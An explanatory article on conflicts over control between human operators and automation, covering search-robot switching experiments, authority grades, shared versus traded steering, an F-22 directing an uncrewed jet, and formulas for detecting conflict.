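These explanations can overlap. A machine can also head for the right destination by a route the person objects to. In the user study for *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which tested ways of sharing the steering of a robot, participants complained that the robot sometimes ignored their commands and approached the goal in ways they did not want.

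*Heuristic-based method for conflict discovery of shared control* (Vanderhaegen, 2021) offers a way to look for such causes before an accident. The method is to check whether the driver and the automation are each competent, available and able to act. Vanderhaegen applied it to a car with lane keeping and cruise control, and found conflicts in which the driver's reasoning and the system's could be confused with each other. A driver can be competent and attentive but unable to act in time, which would produce a struggle for control without any distrust.

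### The software's two assumptions

The search robot's software can take control from the operator or hand it over, and it does so when the robot stays too far below the speed an expert planner recommends. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin first used a single fixed threshold, but in a pilot test the software switched far too often. They replaced the threshold with fuzzy logic, which lets a shortfall in speed count as partly medium and partly large. The software switches only when "large" is the better description. After each switch, it restarts its running average and can't switch again for a couple of seconds.

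The design rests on two assumptions about the people and software involved:

- The operator is willing to give up control, or to receive it, when the software decides to switch.
- Whoever receives control is able to correct the poor performance.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin conclude that a conflict arises when the operator is unwilling to hand over control, the software is unable to correct poor performance, or both. Distrust would make an operator unwilling, because someone who expects the software to drive badly won't want to hand over. But both problems can also occur when the software has the wrong goal. At the hazard sign, the software could not correct the "poor performance" because the operator was deliberately going somewhere else, and the operator was unwilling to let it try. An investigator who finds that an operator refused to hand over therefore still has to find out why.

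Every takeover by this software involves machine distrust, so the remaining questions are whether the software's low estimate was right and why the operator resisted.

### The real-robot experiment

Twelve volunteers drove a real robot through part of a university building. In each of three search areas, they had to stop in the centre and memorise the positions of a hazard sign and a stuffed animal that represented a victim. After leaving, they sketched what they had found on a floor plan. A box that was not on the map narrowed one entrance, and shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner. Each person completed the mission under three arrangements, in varying order.

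| Average per mission | Joypad only | Only the operator could switch | Both could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control switches | None | 9.08 | 15.08 |
| Switches by the software | None | None | 3.42 |
| Switches by the operator | None | 9.08 | 11.66 |
| Completion time | 366 seconds | 328 seconds | 350 seconds |

Giving the software the power to switch added six switches per mission. The software made 3.42 of these, and the operators made about 2.6 more than they had when they alone could switch. If the operators' other switching stayed the same, they reversed about three in four of the software's decisions. This is a rough estimate, since the software could also have made some switches that the operators would otherwise have made themselves.

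Many participants generally trusted the software and said that some of its switches had made sense, but they felt that it restricted their driving. Others thought its help was redundant because they could easily press the button themselves. These comments are evidence against a general distrust of the software, but they don't show what an operator expected at the moment of a particular override, when trust may have been much lower.

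An earlier experiment with the same software gives better evidence. Sixteen people drove a simulated robot from one point to another and back, with no reason to explore. There were 13.6 switches per trial when both the operator and the software could switch and 10.4 when only the operator could, a difference that was not statistically significant. The software made 1.3 of the 13.6. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin report that it made no intrusive attempts to switch, because the operators kept to the simple navigation it was designed for.

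Eight of the twelve people in the real-robot experiment had also taken part in the previous experiment. A settled distrust would probably have shown in both, whereas a wrong goal explains why the conflicts appeared once operators had something to inspect. However, the real building also had weak Wi-Fi and an unmapped box, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. When operators struggled through the narrowed entrance, the software treated their slow progress as bad driving, so missing context also caused some of the conflict.

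The evidence on timing is thinner. The two-second pause after each switch did not prevent the fights, evidently because it was too short. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin suggest that the fights develop over several seconds or more, but the experiment did not test a longer pause.

Missions in which the software switched more often also took longer (*r* = 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The conflicts may have slowed people down, or the software may have intervened more often with people who were already slow. Panagopoulos and colleagues found that a later version, which infers the operator's goal and attention, roughly halved the number of conflicts. This supports the goal explanation, although inferring attention may also have contributed.

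### Trust and shared understanding over five trials

Chiou, McCabe and colleagues looked directly for a link between trust and switching control. Twenty people drove a simulated search robot through five identical trials. For ten of them, only the operator could switch control, and for the other ten, the robot could too. After each trial, they rated six statements from 1 to 5, two each on trust in the robot, confidence in themselves and shared understanding. The two on shared understanding covered how accurately the operator and the robot had perceived each other's intentions.

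When both the operator and the robot could switch, operators who reported more shared understanding made fewer switches themselves (*ρ* = −0.66) and finished sooner (*ρ* = −0.72). The rank correlation *ρ* is −1 when one measure always falls as the other rises. Trust in the robot did not correlate significantly with switching or speed.

The study can't support the conclusion that understanding matters and trust doesn't, because both correlations come from only ten people. With so few people, the plausible range for the first correlation is about −0.05 to −0.9. A correlation also has to be stronger than about 0.65 in either direction to be significant, so the study would probably have missed a moderate link between trust and switching. Comparing three scores with six other measures gives 18 correlations for this group, and about one of these would look significant by chance.

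Trust was also close to the top of the scale. In this group it averaged 4.6 in the first trial and 4.9 in the fifth, and it varied so little between people that nobody can have averaged much below 4. The study therefore has almost no information about operators who distrusted the robot.

Nor did it contain much conflict. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, report the switches in the same set-up:

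| Average per trial, when both could switch | First trial | Fifth trial |
|---|---|---|
| All switches | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Switches by the software | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Switches by the operator | 4.7 | 3.1 |

Even if operators had reversed every switch the software made, most of their own switches must have had another purpose. In each trial, the experimenters added 30 seconds of noise to the laser scanner, a good reason to drive by hand, and 30 seconds of visual puzzles, a good reason to let the software drive. Operators with a better understanding may have made fewer unnecessary switches. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who has just had to correct the robot repeatedly is unlikely to report that it perceived their intentions.

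#### Locus of control

When only the operator could switch, people with a more internal locus of control had lower trust (*ρ* = −0.67), but they did not switch significantly more or use autonomous driving significantly less. When both the operator and the system could switch, locus of control was not significantly correlated with trust or any other measure.

Chiou, McCabe and colleagues suggest that people who feel solely responsible for the result are reluctant to hand over control, so they get little chance to learn how well the robot drives. Software that can take control gives them that experience whether or not they choose it. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with the finding that operators with an internal locus of control used autonomous driving about as much as the others. The sample was also narrow, since 16 of the 20 people had a high internal locus, four were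 average and none had an external one.

A low trust rating may reflect the operator's general outlook and may not lead to more takeovers. A need for control could also cause conflict without distrust. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues cite a shared-control study by Acharya and others in which people with a high internal locus of control gave the most commands and often conflicted with the robot.

### Distrust as a result of conflict

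Even a strong correlation between distrust and conflict would not show which came first. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* provides evidence that conflict can come first, because the researchers set the amount of conflict and then measured trust. Participants carried out small tasks in a simulated smart home. In one scenario, they turned on the lights and the home turned them off to save energy. When they tried again, the lights stayed off. Low-conflict scenarios contained at most one mild disagreement, while high-conflict scenarios contained more than three.

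The researchers collected 324 responses, removed unreliable ones, and found that conflict affected trust. But the experiment measured only first impressions, and the instructions warned participants that the home might refuse some commands. At the highest level of automation, participants could not stop the home from acting, so there was less of a contest for control than with the search robot.

A conflict over control can create distrust that causes the next conflict. Suppose the software drives away from the hazard sign because it has an old goal. The operator takes back control and now expects more interruptions. In the next corridor the software has the right goal, but the operator overrides it immediately. Distrust caused this second override, but the old goal caused the first, so an investigator should explain the first override separately from later ones. A trust rating from the end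 of the mission can't establish what the operator thought at the start.

### Experiments that separate trust from understanding

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) kept a robot's software the same and changed only what people knew about its goal. Twenty-five people used a joystick to move a robot arm that predicted which object they wanted and helped them reach it. In some rounds, the arm did not communicate its prediction. In others, a screen or a voice gave either the most likely object or a fuller list of possible objects with confidence levels.

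Compared with no feedback, all four kinds of feedback reduced corrections in both tasks, but trust rose significantly in only one of the eight comparisons, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. Knowing a machine's goal can therefore help people work better with it, even without a clear rise in trust. However, a "correction" here was not a takeover but a change in the robot's guess, which Belsare and colleagues used as a sign that the person had adjusted the joystick. Some of the benefit may also have come through trust, which rose from 4.40 to 5.28 in another comparison, although that rise was not significant after allowing for the number of tests.

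Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) measured takeovers in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*. They recruited 400 people online to work with a simulated drone that chose between two places to search, and varied how capable the drone was and how willing it was to take risks. Before each flight, participants could let the drone choose or give up points to take control. Half of them believed another person was making the drone's decisions.

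Among participants who knew they were working with a robot, trust alone predicted takeovers poorly. Xie and colleagues compared statistical models using AIC, a measure of accuracy with a penalty for complexity, on which lower scores are better. The trust-only model scored 82 points worse than a full model that also included the drone's perceived capability, its perceived risk-taking and the participant's own risk preference. Removing perceived risk-taking worsened the full model's score by 84 points, while removing perceived capability worsened it by 39. People who liked risk tended to leave a risk-taking drone in control, while cautious people tended to take over from it.

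Participants who thought they had a human partner reported more trust than those with a robot, but did not let their partner decide significantly more often. The search-robot study also reported that trust and takeovers don't always go together, but this experiment is much better evidence for it, with 200 people in each group. However, the drone could not take control back, so the experiment explains the first override better than it explains a back-and-forth struggle for control.

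### An experiment to tell the causes apart

A decisive test would separately vary the robot's reliability and the information it has about the operator's intent. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) shows that a similar design is practical by separately varying how reliably a simulated car stopped at intersections and whether people could see what the car had detected.

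For the search robot, the software's reliability should vary only during practice. Half the operators would practise with software that drives well, and half with a version that stalls and clips walls. Everyone would then use the good version in the test. If the software also drove badly during the test, the researchers could not tell whether operators were reacting to its latest mistake or to an expectation they already held.

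During the test, operators would leave the planned route to read signs, saying each new destination aloud. For half the operators in each practice group, an experimenter would enter that destination into the software. For the others, the software would keep the old one. The screen would always show the software's current destination. The software would take over at the same planned points for everyone, and if the operator reversed a takeover, it would try again. The main result would be the share of takeovers that operators reverse.

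| Explanation | Good practice, new goal | Good practice, old goal | Bad practice, new goal | Bad practice, old goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust alone | Few reversals | Few | Many | Many |
| Wrong goal alone | Few | Many | Few | Many |
| Only the two together | Few | Few | Few | Many |
| Either one | Few | Many | Many | Many |
| Context or timing alone | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |

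Researchers could distinguish between the last two causes by adding a round in which the software waits until the operator releases the joypad before taking control. Fewer reversals would suggest that timing was the cause. If operators still took control back whenever the robot reached an unmapped box, missing context would be the better explanation.

Before the first takeover and after each one, operators should rate their trust in the software's driving and, separately, in its decisions to switch. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues recommend repeated ratings of this kind because their questionnaire did not distinguish the two kinds of trust. The first rating would confirm that bad practice had lowered trust. If trust later fell mainly among operators whose software had the old goal, conflict would be causing distrust.

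The experiment would need far more people than the earlier ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, it would have to compare about 64 people with 64 others. Four groups of 32 would allow this comparison for both reliability and knowledge of the goal.

### Questions for logs and interviews

An investigator can't rerun an accident under four conditions, but can look for the same differences in the evidence. Counting overrides, as Banik and Hovakimyan do, is not enough, because the count would be the same whether the person distrusted the machine or kept correcting its goal.

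Before looking for distrust, the investigator should check for a malfunction and find out whether the person knew who was in control. The questions below can then help separate the remaining causes.

| Question | Where to look | Points towards distrust | Points towards another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where were the person and the machine each trying to go? | Stored goal, path and camera recording | The same place | Different places: wrong goal |
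| Did the person have information that the machine lacked? | Map, sensor data and radio messages | No | Yes: missing context |
| What was the person doing just before the machine took over? | Control inputs | Nothing that a switch would disrupt | A turn or another unfinished action: poor timing |
| Did the person override the machine even when it was doing well? | Mode changes and performance | Yes, in many situations | Only during detours or near certain obstacles |
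| When did the person start to override it sooner? | Time from each takeover to its reversal | From the first takeover | After earlier fights: distrust as a result |
| What did the person expect the machine to do next? | Interview | Drive badly | Drive well to the wrong place |
| Would they have let it continue if it had been going to the right place? | Interview | No | Yes |
| Did they think they could do the task better themselves? | Interview and earlier ratings | No, but they expected the machine to fail | Yes, although they thought the machine was good: high self-confidence |

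Interviews should start before the person sees the log, since learning the machine's goal may change what they remember expecting. The investigator should also compare the overrides with the person's usual behaviour. In the simulated search-robot experiment, people who switched often when only they could switch also tended to switch often when the software could switch too (*r* = 0.85). An operator who takes control back ten times in a mission may do the same on missions without any conflict.

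## Deciding in advance who may take control from whom

A fight for control can start without distrust, so designers can't rely on trust alone to prevent one. Before the mission, they can also decide, for each thing that both the person and the system can control, whether either may take control of it from the other.

### Three grades of authority

Tessier and Dehais distinguish three grades of authority over a resource:

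- access: an agent may use the resource, but only when it is free;
- pre-emptability: an agent may take the resource while the other agent is using it;
- control guarantee: once an agent has the resource, the other cannot take it away.

An agent's grade can differ from one rival to another. For example, a search robot's operator might be able to take control of the motors from the software but not from a supervisor.

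In *Authority management in human-robot systems*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010) worked out what happens for each pairing of grades. The table applies their results to an operator and software. The first two rows can also be reversed, with the software in the stronger position.

| Operator may | Software may | Who is sure of keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | Not use it | The operator |
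| Take it | Use it when free | The operator |
| Take it | Take it | Neither |
| Use it when free | Use it when free | Whoever has it |

As the last column suggests, designers can't grant the control guarantee separately from the right to take control. An agent has the guarantee only if the other agent can't take the resource. If both agents may take control, neither can count on keeping it, even for the few seconds it takes to finish a turn.

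When two agents can each take control, they may keep taking it from each other indefinitely, because each takeover recreates the reason for the next. Each time the operator returned to the hazard sign, the robot stopped making progress, which triggered the software to take over. The software then drove the robot away, which gave the operator a reason to intervene again. A pause between takeovers slows this cycle, but the cycle ends only when something else changes, for example when the operator finishes reading the sign or enters a new goal.

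If two agents must each wait for the other to release control, they will not fight over it, but they may stall. Suppose the operator is driving a robot when the radio link drops. The software is allowed to use the motors only after the operator releases them, which the operator can no longer do. The robot then stands still until the link returns or the battery runs out. To prevent this, the designers could have the software treat several seconds without a signal from the operator as a release.

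What counts as releasing control also matters when one side has final authority. In the low-battery experiment at ISAE, the participants could always retake the robot, but letting go of the joystick was enough to give it up. Mercier and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment with one more participant. Four of their 14 participants understood the conflict, after 6 to 35 seconds. For nine of the other ten, the conflict lasted 50 seconds.

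A button that held the robot until the participant deliberately released it would have stopped this back-and-forth, but it would also have let the participant keep the robot at the target until its battery failed.

### An authority table for the search robot

Who controls the motors is a separate question from who controls the rest of the robot. Suppose the search robot also has a camera that can turn and an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors. "Using" the emergency stop means holding the robot still, and "taking" it means ending a stop that the other side began.

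| Resource | Operator may | Software may | Failure this risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Take it | Take it | Repeated mutual override |
| Driving | Take it | Use it when free | The robot stands idle because a distracted operator has not released it |
| Driving | Use it when free | Use it when free | A bad driver keeps control, or the robot stalls when the link drops |
| Camera | Take it | Take it | The picture swings away while the operator is reading a sign |
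| Camera | Take it | Not use it | The operator leaves the camera pointing sideways and misses an obstacle ahead |
| Emergency stop | Take it | Take it | The software restarts a robot that the operator stopped for a good reason |
| Emergency stop | Take it | Use it when free | A false alarm strands the robot until the operator restarts it |
| Emergency stop | Take it | Not use it | The robot hits something while the operator is looking away |

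For the emergency stop, the middle choice is the best of the three. Either side can stop the robot, only the operator can end a stop that the operator ordered, and the worst likely result is a delay. The right choice for driving depends more on the mission. A robot that stands idle for a minute during a routine inspection does little harm, but the same delay in a search for victims could lead to a death.

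The rows also affect each other. Mercier and colleagues represent a robot's plan as a graph of everything it depends on. In their example, driving to a waypoint requires energy, a known position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles, and losing any of these affects the whole task. The emergency stop affects driving in the same way, so software that may not take the motors from the operator can still halt them with the stop. If it could do this for a reason as loose as "no progress towards the goal", the operator would keep restarting the robot and the conflict would move from the motors to the stop. The software therefore needs a much narrower reason to stop the robot, such as an imminent collision.

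An authority table also doesn't specify where the software will go next. In another example from Mercier and colleagues, the robot is allowed to steer and the operator is allowed to take over the steering. The operator gets control as soon as they move the joystick, but the robot's plan can no longer work, and only the operator knows the new destination. At the hazard sign, final authority would have let the operator read without interruption while they held the controls. Once they let go, the software would still have headed for the old goal.

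### Who should have the final say

#### The person

If only the person can change the level of autonomy, they can take over as soon as they expect trouble, including trouble that the software can't detect. Tessier and Dehais call this adjustable autonomy. But performance suffers when the operator reacts slowly or wrongly. They add that designers often treat the operator as an infallible last resort. The low-battery experiment is a good argument against doing so, because most participants took control at exactly the wrong time.

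Giving the person authority over the machine is a sensible default when the machine may lack important information and a delay does little harm. It also makes responsibility clearer, provided the person has enough time and information to use that authority.

#### The machine, in a narrow emergency

A machine can react faster than a person, and its designers can specify its behaviour precisely if they can specify the situation. Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft and automatic emergency braking in cars are two examples. The driver normally has control, but de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) explain in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that automation may switch itself on and override the driver when time is very short. The braking system then brings the car to a full stop.

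Tessier and Dehais point out that if changes of control are left to the machine, the person can't take over when they believe it is behaving wrongly. A narrow trigger reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a faulty sensor can activate the system, as with flight envelope protection. The machine's authority should also end with the emergency. Otherwise, a system that was right to brake could go on to decide when the driver may leave.

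#### Both equally

Equal authority, as in mixed-initiative control, lets people and machines make up for each other's lapses. Tessier and Dehais write that this seems the best approach in principle but needs proper tuning. They criticise an earlier model in which people and machines compare their decisions, because it can detect a disagreement but has no rule for who has priority.

One simple rule would let the software take control once for a given reason. If the operator took control back, the software could not take it again for that reason until the operator set a new goal or stopped responding. The software could still help an inattentive operator, but an attentive one would have to overrule it only once. Nobody has tested this rule on the search robot, and it would work badly with an operator who reverses takeovers out of habit.

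#### Neither without the other's consent

Another option is to transfer control only when both sides agree. Under this rule, the software would have asked to take over at the hazard sign, and the operator would have refused. The refusal would have been informative, since an attentive operator who rejects help while making no progress may well have a different goal.

The search experiment with the real robot gives a rough idea of how often a consent rule would interrupt operators. If operators had refused the same takeovers that they reversed, the rule would have replaced about 2.6 reversals per mission with 3.4 questions. This would be an improvement only if answering a question disrupts the operator less than losing control of the robot and taking it back.

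A machine's consent to a handover is meaningful only if the machine has some basis for refusing. *A Learning Approach for Extending Human-Robot Collaboration to Manufacturing-Specific Tasks* (Owan, 2019) studies remotely operated robots in hard-to-reach parts of a factory, where uncertainty about the robot's placement leads to errors. Owan's method estimates the target's position from the robot's movements and the forces on it while a person is steering, then passes control between person and machine according to how uncertain that estimate is. Under a consent rule, a robot could use the same uncertainty to refuse a handover it isn't ready for.

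The main difficulty with requiring consent is deciding what to do when one side doesn't answer. If silence counts as agreement, the software can rescue a robot whose operator has fainted, but it can also take over from an operator who is too busy to reply. If silence counts as refusal, the busy operator keeps control, but the robot whose operator has fainted stalls. The default therefore decides who has final authority when it matters most. Consent suits handovers that can wait, such as passing the robot to the software for a long corridor, but not emergencies. Designers can also let the two sides negotiate when they disagree, but they still need a default in case the negotiation fails.

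### Sharing the controls or taking turns

The three grades apply to traded control. In shared control, neither side needs to take the steering from the other, so designers decide how strongly each can steer. Cars often use haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the software's steering as a force on the wheel and can give way or push back.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and traded control in a driving simulator. Twenty-four drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and steered a car along a winding two-lane road. They had no pedals, and the car kept to 50 kilometres per hour. They had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming cars. After practice, each person drove once by hand and, in random order, four times with shared control and four times with traded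 control.

Under traded control, the driver took over by applying a torque, or turning force, of more than 0.2 newton metres, a light pull. The software then stopped steering altogether. It began to resume steering only after the driver's torque had stayed below the limit for more than a second. In terms of the grades, the driver could take the steering at any time, and the software had to wait for the driver to release it.

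On every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected them, and the driver had to prevent a crash. The table gives the differences between the two arrangements in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied overall.

| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | 1.33 longer | Yes |
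| Shortest time to a collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 shorter | Yes |
| Driver's greatest torque on the wheel | 0.57 higher | Yes |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 fewer | Yes |
| Driver and software steering against each other | 0.10 less | No |
| Deviation from the software's path | 0.10 less | No |

These results favour shared control for catching a silent failure, but less strongly than the first row suggests. George and colleagues measured reaction time up to the moment the driver took over under traded control, but up to the moment the driver's torque opposed the software's under shared control. A driver who was holding the wheel steady could have opposed the software as soon as it began to swerve, without having noticed the danger. The takeover counts have the same problem, because under shared control each new episode of opposed steering counted as a takeover.

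The time to a collision is a fairer comparison because it was measured the same way for both. It also favoured shared control, but the difference was small (*p* = 0.03) and was one of eight that George and colleagues tested, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

Shared control did not clearly reduce conflict over steering. The more the driver and software steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. The software followed a fixed path without adapting to the driver, so drivers felt understood to the extent that its steering happened to match what they wanted. The number of takeovers was not clearly related to any of the ratings. For a designer or investigator, opposing steering force is therefore probably a better sign of trouble than the number of takeovers.

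Drivers complained about both arrangements. Four mentioned the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers, a problem that George and colleagues link to traded control. Others felt forces that opposed their intentions, and one felt less responsible under shared control because the software seemed to force them into certain moves.

George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary. The participants were students and researchers at one university, all aged 23 to 36, and both systems were deliberately simple. The traded version had no warnings or requests to take over, although these would not have helped with a failure that the software had missed. The drivers also knew that the automation could fail, and it failed on every drive. On a real road, where failures are rare, people who have handed over the steering may be even slower to react.

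De Winter and colleagues debated the same choice, with one of them arguing for haptic shared control and another for traded control. Supporters say that shared control keeps drivers involved, so they can catch the automation's errors. An earlier critique by de Winter and Dodou found that shared control improved performance only slightly over driving by hand. The debaters eventually agreed that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones. The simulator results fit this conclusion, since overtaking between oncoming cars is not simple. But direct comparisons are scarce. De Winter and colleagues cite only a few, whereas a single review found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over under traded control.

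Designers can also use both at once. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a car that shares the steering with the driver while cruise control alone manages the speed. Similarly, a search robot could share the steering with its operator in a narrow doorway and drive itself along an empty corridor. The operator would need a clear signal at each change, because the same push on the joypad would adjust the robot's course in the doorway but give the operator full control in the corridor.

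### An F-22 pilot and an uncrewed aircraft

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by the American company Anduril, while both aircraft were flying. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the test combined tactical command with in-flight control, though the pilot did not fly the uncrewed jet by hand.

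According to an Air Force statement quoted in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), an F-22 pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A. The aircraft's software carried them out through flight manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*, relaying another outlet, adds that the software turned each command into a series of tasks and manoeuvres. The pilot therefore set the aircraft's objectives and left the flying to its software.

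This division matches the Air Force's general plan, which Military Times (2026) describes as letting pilots delegate tactical tasks to drones while retaining command authority. The arrangement has developed in stages. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command a different drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, on 21 October 2025. In the summer of 2026, the YFQ-44A flew alongside crewed fighters, but D'Urso notes that the fighters did not control it.

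The phrase "high-level tactical directives" leaves out most of what an authority table would contain, including what the directives were and how much freedom they gave the software. An outsider can't tell from it whether the pilot could interrupt a manoeuvre, whether the software could refuse a directive it calculated to be unsafe, or what the software would have done if the link had failed. The term "command authority" doesn't answer these questions either, since a pilot could have final authority over targets but none over an evasive turn. The flight is good evidence that the software can follow a pilot's directions, but not of what happens when the pilot and the software would choose different actions.

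More people may also come to share control of these aircraft. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass drones to one another during operations. Each pair of agents needs its own rule for each resource, so a pilot, a ground operator and the software need three rules per resource, and adding a second pilot raises that to six.

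The pilot must also have time to use their authority. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that connecting everything could "risk drowning people in the data". He said that the mental workload was already overwhelming operators, a remark that was not limited to those who direct drones. The pilot in the October flight had only one drone to direct, but Trevithick writes that the planned number per pilot is unclear and that past proposals range from three to eight. If each of eight drones needed one decision a minute, the pilot would have to make one every 7.5 seconds while also flying a fighter.

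Cropsey wants the pilot's choices to be relatively simple and largely intuitive, however complex the systems behind them. An authority table can help by reducing the number of choices. It could, for instance, guarantee the software control of routine manoeuvres and give the pilot the final say over weapons and the mission's goals. The pilot could not then correct a bad manoeuvre directly, so this would be reasonable only if the software flew reliably. Cropsey also recommends making mistakes in simulation before risking lives in the air. Simulations could measure how often pilots with three, five or eight drones notice in time that a drone needs a new order.

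## Detecting and settling a conflict under way

When both the operator and the software can take control, the system needs a way to detect and end a conflict between them. Most remedies that researchers have tested settle the conflict in the person's favour, which works well when the machine has the wrong goal but badly when the person has made the mistake.

### Counting reversals

Under traded control, the clearest sign of conflict is a takeover that the other side soon reverses. Rothfuß (2022), in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, counted a conflict when the software took over from an operator who was driving and the operator had to switch back. This is a better measure than the total number of switches, because many switches are welcome. An operator who gives the software control for a long corridor and takes it back at the door has switched twice without any conflict.

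Software could apply the same measure during a mission by counting only reversals that come within, say, ten seconds of a takeover. But it would detect each conflict only after the first reversal.

People can also report conflicts. When Panagopoulos and colleagues tested the search robot's earlier switching software, the experimenters counted an average of 9.92 conflicts per trial, while participants reported 9.00. With the new version, the averages fell to 4.77 and 3.85. Both dropped by 5.15, so the improvement doesn't depend on who did the counting. Such reports usually arrive too late to stop a conflict, but designers can use them to check an automatic detector.

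### Measuring opposed input

Under shared control neither side has to take over, so there may be no reversals to count. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, therefore measure conflict from both sides' inputs, checking whether they point in opposite directions and whether one side is pushing much harder than the other.

Let *h* be the person's input and *m* the machine's. Each is a pair of numbers that gives the acceleration along two axes. |*h*| is the strength of the person's input, and *h*·*m* is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, which is negative when the inputs oppose each other. The combined strength is *E* = |*h*|² + |*m*|². The measure of opposed direction, *D*, is:

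*D* = ½ × (1 − *h*·*m* / (|*h*| × |*m*| + 0.01)) × *E* / (*E* + 0.01)

*D* is close to 0 when the inputs point the same way and close to 1 when they point in opposite directions. The last factor reduces it when both inputs are tiny, since their direction may then be noise. The 0.01 in each denominator prevents division by zero. The measure of unequal effort, *M*, is:

*M* = (stronger input − weaker input) / (|*h*| + |*m*| + 0.01)

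*M* is 0 when both sides push equally hard and close to 1 when only one of them pushes. Varga and colleagues give the two measures a weight of 4 each and convert the total into an index *c* between 0 and 1:

*s* = 1 / (*E* + 0.01) + 4*D* + 4*M*

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The table covers two cases. In the first, the person pushes up with strength 2 while the machine pushes down with strength 1. In the second, both push up with strength 2.

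| Quantity | (0, 2) against (0, −1) | (0, 2) and (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| *h*·*m* | −2 | 4 |
| *E* | 5 | 8 |
| *D* | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| *M* | 0.332 | 0 |
| *s* | 5.51 | 0.13 |
| Index *c* | 0.996 | 0.53 |

The index separates these two cases clearly. But if neither side touches the controls, *D* and *M* are both 0, and the first term of *s* is 1/0.01, or 100. This makes the index almost exactly 1, so an alarm based on the printed formula would go off when nobody was steering. The index also can't fall below 0.5, because no term in *s* is ever negative.

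This contradicts the paper's description. Varga and colleagues report that the index converged to zero in their simulation once the two goals matched and the inputs faded. They also say the term with *E* is meant to reduce the effect of noisy disagreement between small inputs. A minus sign would give it that effect, so the plus sign is probably a misprint. The next table compares the two versions.

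| Person's input | Machine's input | Index as printed | Index with a minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) | 0.996 | 0.006 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0.998 | 0.997 |

As printed, the formula gives gentle agreement (third row) the same score as an open fight. The minus sign corrects this but not the score in the last row, where the person steers and the machine does nothing. That case scores slightly higher than the fight because the formula weights unequal effort as heavily as opposed direction. A designer who wants an alarm should therefore base it on *D* and record *M* separately.

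The alarm should also sound only after misalignment has lasted for a minimum time. Varga and colleagues define a conflict state as sustained misalignment, but their index covers a single time step of 0.025 seconds, so a brief correction can look like a conflict.

The two inputs must also be in comparable units. At Nagoya, one degree of stabiliser movement affected the aircraft much more than one degree of elevator. A detector that compared the angles directly would have underestimated how strongly the autopilot was opposing the first officer.

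Machine learning can also detect conflicts. Dincer, Al-Saadi and colleagues, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Resolving Conflicts in Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, use a classifier while a person and a robot move an object together, and the robot adapts its behaviour to the result. Designers then don't have to choose the weights by hand, but they usually need recordings in which someone has already marked the conflicts.

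None of these methods shows which side is right. A detector would respond the same way whether the operator was holding the robot at a hazard sign or holding it at a target while its battery ran out.

### Why a short lockout fails

The search robot's earlier software had a lockout that made it wait about two seconds after each switch before switching again, but Chiou and colleagues found that the fights for control continued. A lockout delays the next takeover but does not remove the reason for it, because an operator who is still reading the sign is still making no progress towards the old goal.

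Suppose the lockout lasts two seconds and the software's running average of the error takes another two seconds to reach its limit. If an operator spends a minute at the sign and always takes control back immediately, the software will take over about 15 times. A one-minute lockout would prevent most of these takeovers, but if the operator fainted just after a switch, the robot could stand idle for a minute before the software was allowed to help.

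One possible compromise is to double the lockout each time the operator reverses a takeover. With the same figures, the operator at the sign would face four takeovers in the first minute. An operator who had fainted would not reverse anything, so the lockout would stay short. Nobody has tested this on the search robot, and the software would still interrupt the operator several times before the lockout became long enough to prevent it.

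### Moving the machine's goal towards the person's

Goal yielding removes the disagreement itself. In the version that Varga and colleagues propose, the machine moves its goal a little closer to the person's at every time step:

new machine goal = (1 − *λ*) × old machine goal + *λ* × person's goal

Here *λ* is 0.02 times the conflict index, so the machine gives way faster when the conflict is stronger.

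Varga and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that obeyed the average of the two inputs. The simulated person's goal was at (5, 0) and the machine's at (5, 0.6). The person steered towards their goal with a strength of 7.3 per unit of distance and the machine with 5.2. When neither side yielded, the vehicle settled about 0.25 units from the person's goal, where the two inputs balanced, and the two sides kept pushing against each other indefinitely.

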